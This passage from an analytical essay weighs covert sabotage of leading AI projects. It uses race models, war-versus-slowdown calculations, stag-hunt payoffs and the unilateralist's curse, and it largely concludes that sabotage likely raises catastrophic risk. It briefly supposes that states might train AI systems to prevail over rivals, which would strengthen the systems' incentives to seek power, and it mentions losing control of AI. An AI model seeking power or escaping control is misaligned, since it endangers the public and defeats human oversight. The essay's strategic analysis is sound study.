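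The last row is closest to what covert interference seems able to achieve. A small but lasting cut in safety work easily outweighs the benefit of a short delay. The developer might instead become more careful, as OpenAI did when it used its 11-day pause in 2026 to look for weaknesses in its own systems. But OpenAI chose that pause and knew what it wanted to fix.

An agreement also lets developers plan to pause when a model is capable enough to help with safety research, whereas saboteurs have to act when they can get access. If the interference stays hidden, the developer doesn't know it has extra time. The corrupted data or code may also spoil the developer's safety tests, which could lead it to release a dangerous model that appeared to have passed.

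Fear of sabotage can also lead developers to hide their research. Outside experts can't test a model they have never heard of, and legislators can't debate it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue similarly that racing gives developers a reason to keep their ideas secret, which makes them less accountable to the public.

They also discuss the danger that, in a long standoff, states might train AI systems to police and prevail over their rivals, which would give those systems stronger incentives to seek power. They are unsure how much this would add to the risk, since states would train AI to favour their own interests anyway.

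### Closer competitors and cut corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) use game theory in *Racing to the Precipice* to show why a close race can make developers less careful. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus s finishes first, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

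Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Consider the case in which every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning would be worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s·(1 − e). The second team therefore doesn't try to overtake as long as

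s·(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses the highest safety that still keeps it in front, which is its lead divided by enmity (Δ/e), capped at 1. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.6, the chance of disaster is 40%. If sabotage of the leader reduces its lead to 0.2, the chance rises to 80%. If the second team is sabotaged instead and the lead grows to 0.8, the chance falls to 20%.

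Sabotage can also increase enmity. A leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6 when enmity is 0.5, but only 0.3 when enmity is 1. So even an attack that leaves the gap unchanged could make the race more dangerous.

The next table gives the average chance of disaster under Armstrong and colleagues' formulas when μ is 1.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
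|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Teams are safest here when they don't know where they stand, because they have less reason to take risks. That may be a problem for MAIM, which relies on rivals watching each other closely. But when enmity is 0.5, teams that already know their own capabilities are safer if they also know the others'. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing technology and merging projects, and note that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

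These results depend on the strong assumptions that there is one race with one winner, that every team is equally hostile to every other, and that safety always slows a team down. Teams in the model can't attack each other or make agreements, so applying it to sabotage means extending it. The model also ignores time, so a delay that affects every team equally changes nothing. Real developers may have more room for caution, because some safety work makes their products more reliable. Still, the model shows a potential harm from sabotage that counting months of delay would miss. Leading developers are only months apart, so an attack on the one in front could easily turn a modest lead into a very close race.

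### War, a slowdown or an unopposed race

Delaney compares three possible outcomes if the United States leads and China decides whether to interfere. Interference could escalate into nuclear war or lead to a long slowdown that both countries negotiate. If China doesn't interfere, the United States could race to superintelligence alone.

How bad the first outcome is depends mainly on the lasting harm from a nuclear war. For both the slowdown and the unopposed race, the value is the chance of solving alignment multiplied by the value of the future that would follow if it is solved. The slowdown gives more time to solve alignment and would lead to a future that the two countries share, whereas the United States would dominate the future after an unopposed race.

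To see which beliefs favour interference, let a₀ be the chance of solving alignment in a race and a₁ the chance after a slowdown. Give both successful futures a value of 1, and give nuclear war the same value as losing control of AI, which is 0. If interference always leads either to war, with probability w, or to a slowdown, it is better than an unopposed race when

(1 − w)·a₁ > a₀, or w < 1 − a₀/a₁

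| Belief about alignment | Chance of success in a race | Chance after a slowdown | Highest acceptable risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly impossible without a long pause | 5% | 50% | 90% |
| Time helps a fair amount | 50% | 70% | 29% |
| Fairly easy in any case | 90% | 95% | 5% |
| Very hard, and time barely helps | 10% | 11% | 9% |

Pessimism about alignment isn't enough to justify interference without an expectation that a slowdown would help. The person in the last row is almost as pessimistic as the person in the first, but doesn't expect it to help. The war risk someone would accept also depends on how they value different futures. In the second row, it falls from 29% to 11% for an American who thinks a future shared with China would be worth 20% less than one the United States dominates.

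Delaney mentions less extreme outcomes, such as a limited war or continued racing. For covert interference, the likeliest result is a short delay, after which both countries carry on. Let h be the chance that interference leads to a slowdown, and assume that otherwise, unless there is a war, the race continues as before. Interference then lowers the risk if

h·(a₁ − a₀) > w·a₀

With a 10% chance of a slowdown, the person in the second row would accept a 4% risk of war. The person in the first row would still accept a 90% risk, but only 9% if the chance of a slowdown were 1%.

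Suppose that interference also makes developers slightly less careful, which lowers the chance of solving alignment by 2 percentage points whenever the race continues. For the person in the second row, this cancels about nine-tenths of the benefit, and the acceptable risk of war falls to around 0.4%. Isolated acts of covert sabotage therefore probably raise catastrophic risk unless they have a real prospect of causing a slowdown and that slowdown would greatly improve the chance of solving alignment.

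These calculations should include only the extra risk of war that interference adds. A race also carries a risk of war, because AI might help states find each other's nuclear weapons and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they can't determine whether a race or a system of deterrence has the greater risk of nuclear escalation.

### The case against racing

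Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI is in no country's interest, not even the likely winner's. They prefer cooperation and, with much less confidence, perhaps some carefully designed forms of deterrence. Their argument compares two sets of payoffs, which the table shows for country A. Country B's are the mirror image.

| What the countries do | Payoff to A, according to supporters of racing | Payoff to A, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
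|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 5 |
| Only A races | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only B races | 0 | 0 |

The first set of payoffs creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which A does better by racing whatever B does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both race because racing makes a catastrophe more likely. They also lower the payoff for racing alone, because a country that builds AGI first might not gain a decisive advantage, and raise the payoff when neither races, because cooperation and deterrence could limit the dangers. These changes turn the game into a stag hunt, in which A should hold back if it expects B to hold back and race if it expects B to race.

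In a stag hunt, whether A should hold back depends on how much it trusts B to do the same. If A thinks B will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 5q to A and racing is worth 3q + (1 − q), so A should hold back if q is above one-third. If the threat of sabotage reduces the payoff for racing alone from 3 to 1, the threshold falls to one-fifth, which makes restraint easier. But if B actually sabotages A's project, A may conclude that B is trying to win, and q could fall below one-fifth. The exact thresholds mean little, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of their payoffs to matter.

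In 2025 they judged that no race to AGI had started yet, partly because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI and researchers still moved between countries. They warned that if one country began to race, it could cause its rival to do the same. Sabotage could have the same effect if the target took it as proof that the race had started.

They don't say whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, because they think nobody could be that certain. They also leave open whether states should pursue deterrence, which might buy time but could escalate. They support cooperation, including joint safety research and agreements that the parties can verify and enforce.

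### The unilateralist's curse

Anyone convinced that interference would make the world safer has reason to consider why others who could do the same have held back. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that when several actors can each take a step alone, the one who most overestimates its benefits tends to take it, and so decides for everyone. This can happen even if they all want what is best for the world.

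If N actors each have a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful act to be worthwhile, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten actors each have an independent 10% chance of making the mistake, the chance that at least one of them makes it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The chance would be lower if they relied on the same evidence, because they would tend to be right or wrong together.

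Only a few states could seriously disrupt a leading AI project, but if each of four states has a 10% chance of acting, the chance that at least one does is 34%. Many more actors, including companies and individuals, could do some damage. If each of 1,000 employees with access to a project has a 0.1% chance of interfering, the chance that at least one does is 63%. States and companies also gain from a rival's delay, which makes it easier for them to convince themselves that sabotage would serve the common good.

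The same problem arises when any one actor can spoil something that needs everyone's cooperation. A safe and useful AI project might fail because the most pessimistic potential saboteur misjudged it. But the curse applies to AI developers too. If ten companies consider building a dangerous system, the one that most underestimates the danger may go ahead. A saboteur could therefore claim to be correcting someone else's unilateral decision, although the decision to sabotage could also be mistaken.

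Bostrom and colleagues suggest that actors share their reasoning, demand stronger evidence before acting alone, or defer to a law or a vote. A covert saboteur can hardly consult others without revealing the plan. Deferring to national law doesn't solve the problem between states either, because the government with the most favorable view of an operation will permit it. Bostrom and colleagues also propose a rule that requires no communication, under which an actor goes ahead only if it believes most of those able to do the same would approve.

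Bostrom and colleagues' advice on the unilateralist's curse has critics. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises their own admission that, judged by history, it is unclear whether more conformity would have helped. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have opposed it, but they answer that people may remember successful acts of defiance better than failures. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects to treating the curse as affecting all agents regardless of how they reason. Bostrom and colleagues also calculate that actors who allow for the curse do much better, but a frightened government or an angry employee may not reason so carefully.

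Ellsberg's case is also a weak precedent for covert sabotage. He gave the public information it could use to judge the war, whereas a covert saboteur decides for everyone else and hides the evidence.

### Sabotage by companies and individuals

The legal uncertainty that protects states doesn't protect private saboteurs. In most countries, laws against computer misuse, property damage and the theft of trade secrets cover most of what they could do. The engineer who deleted his Beijing firm's data received nearly six years in prison. A saboteur who acted to prevent a catastrophe might plead necessity, but courts generally require that the danger was imminent and that there was no lawful alternative. Either would be hard to prove about an AI system that doesn't exist yet.

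The moral objections go beyond breaking the law. Nobody has given a private saboteur the authority to take risks on other people's behalf, and the people harmed may have no connection to the dangerous project. For example, a data centre that trains AI may also serve hospitals. If the target blames a foreign government, one person's act could start a conflict between states. Sabotage could also discredit people who are trying to slow AI development by legal means, and lead companies to treat worried employees as threats.

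People who think the danger is extreme can reply that AI developers are also risking everyone's lives without permission, and that if a project were very likely to kill everyone, stopping it would justify breaking the law and damaging some computers. This reply is somewhat persuasive if one accepts its premises. But the saboteur would also have to be right that this project was the dangerous one and that damaging it would prevent the catastrophe, when a competitor might reach the same point a few months later.

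Barnett and Scher expect disaster if superintelligence is built soon, but they prefer an agreed halt to mutual threats of sabotage. One of their reasons is that even if the United States and China stopped fearing domination by each other, both might still rush towards superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it. They also say it could take decades of research to make resuming development safe, far longer than any private saboteur could hold back the whole industry.
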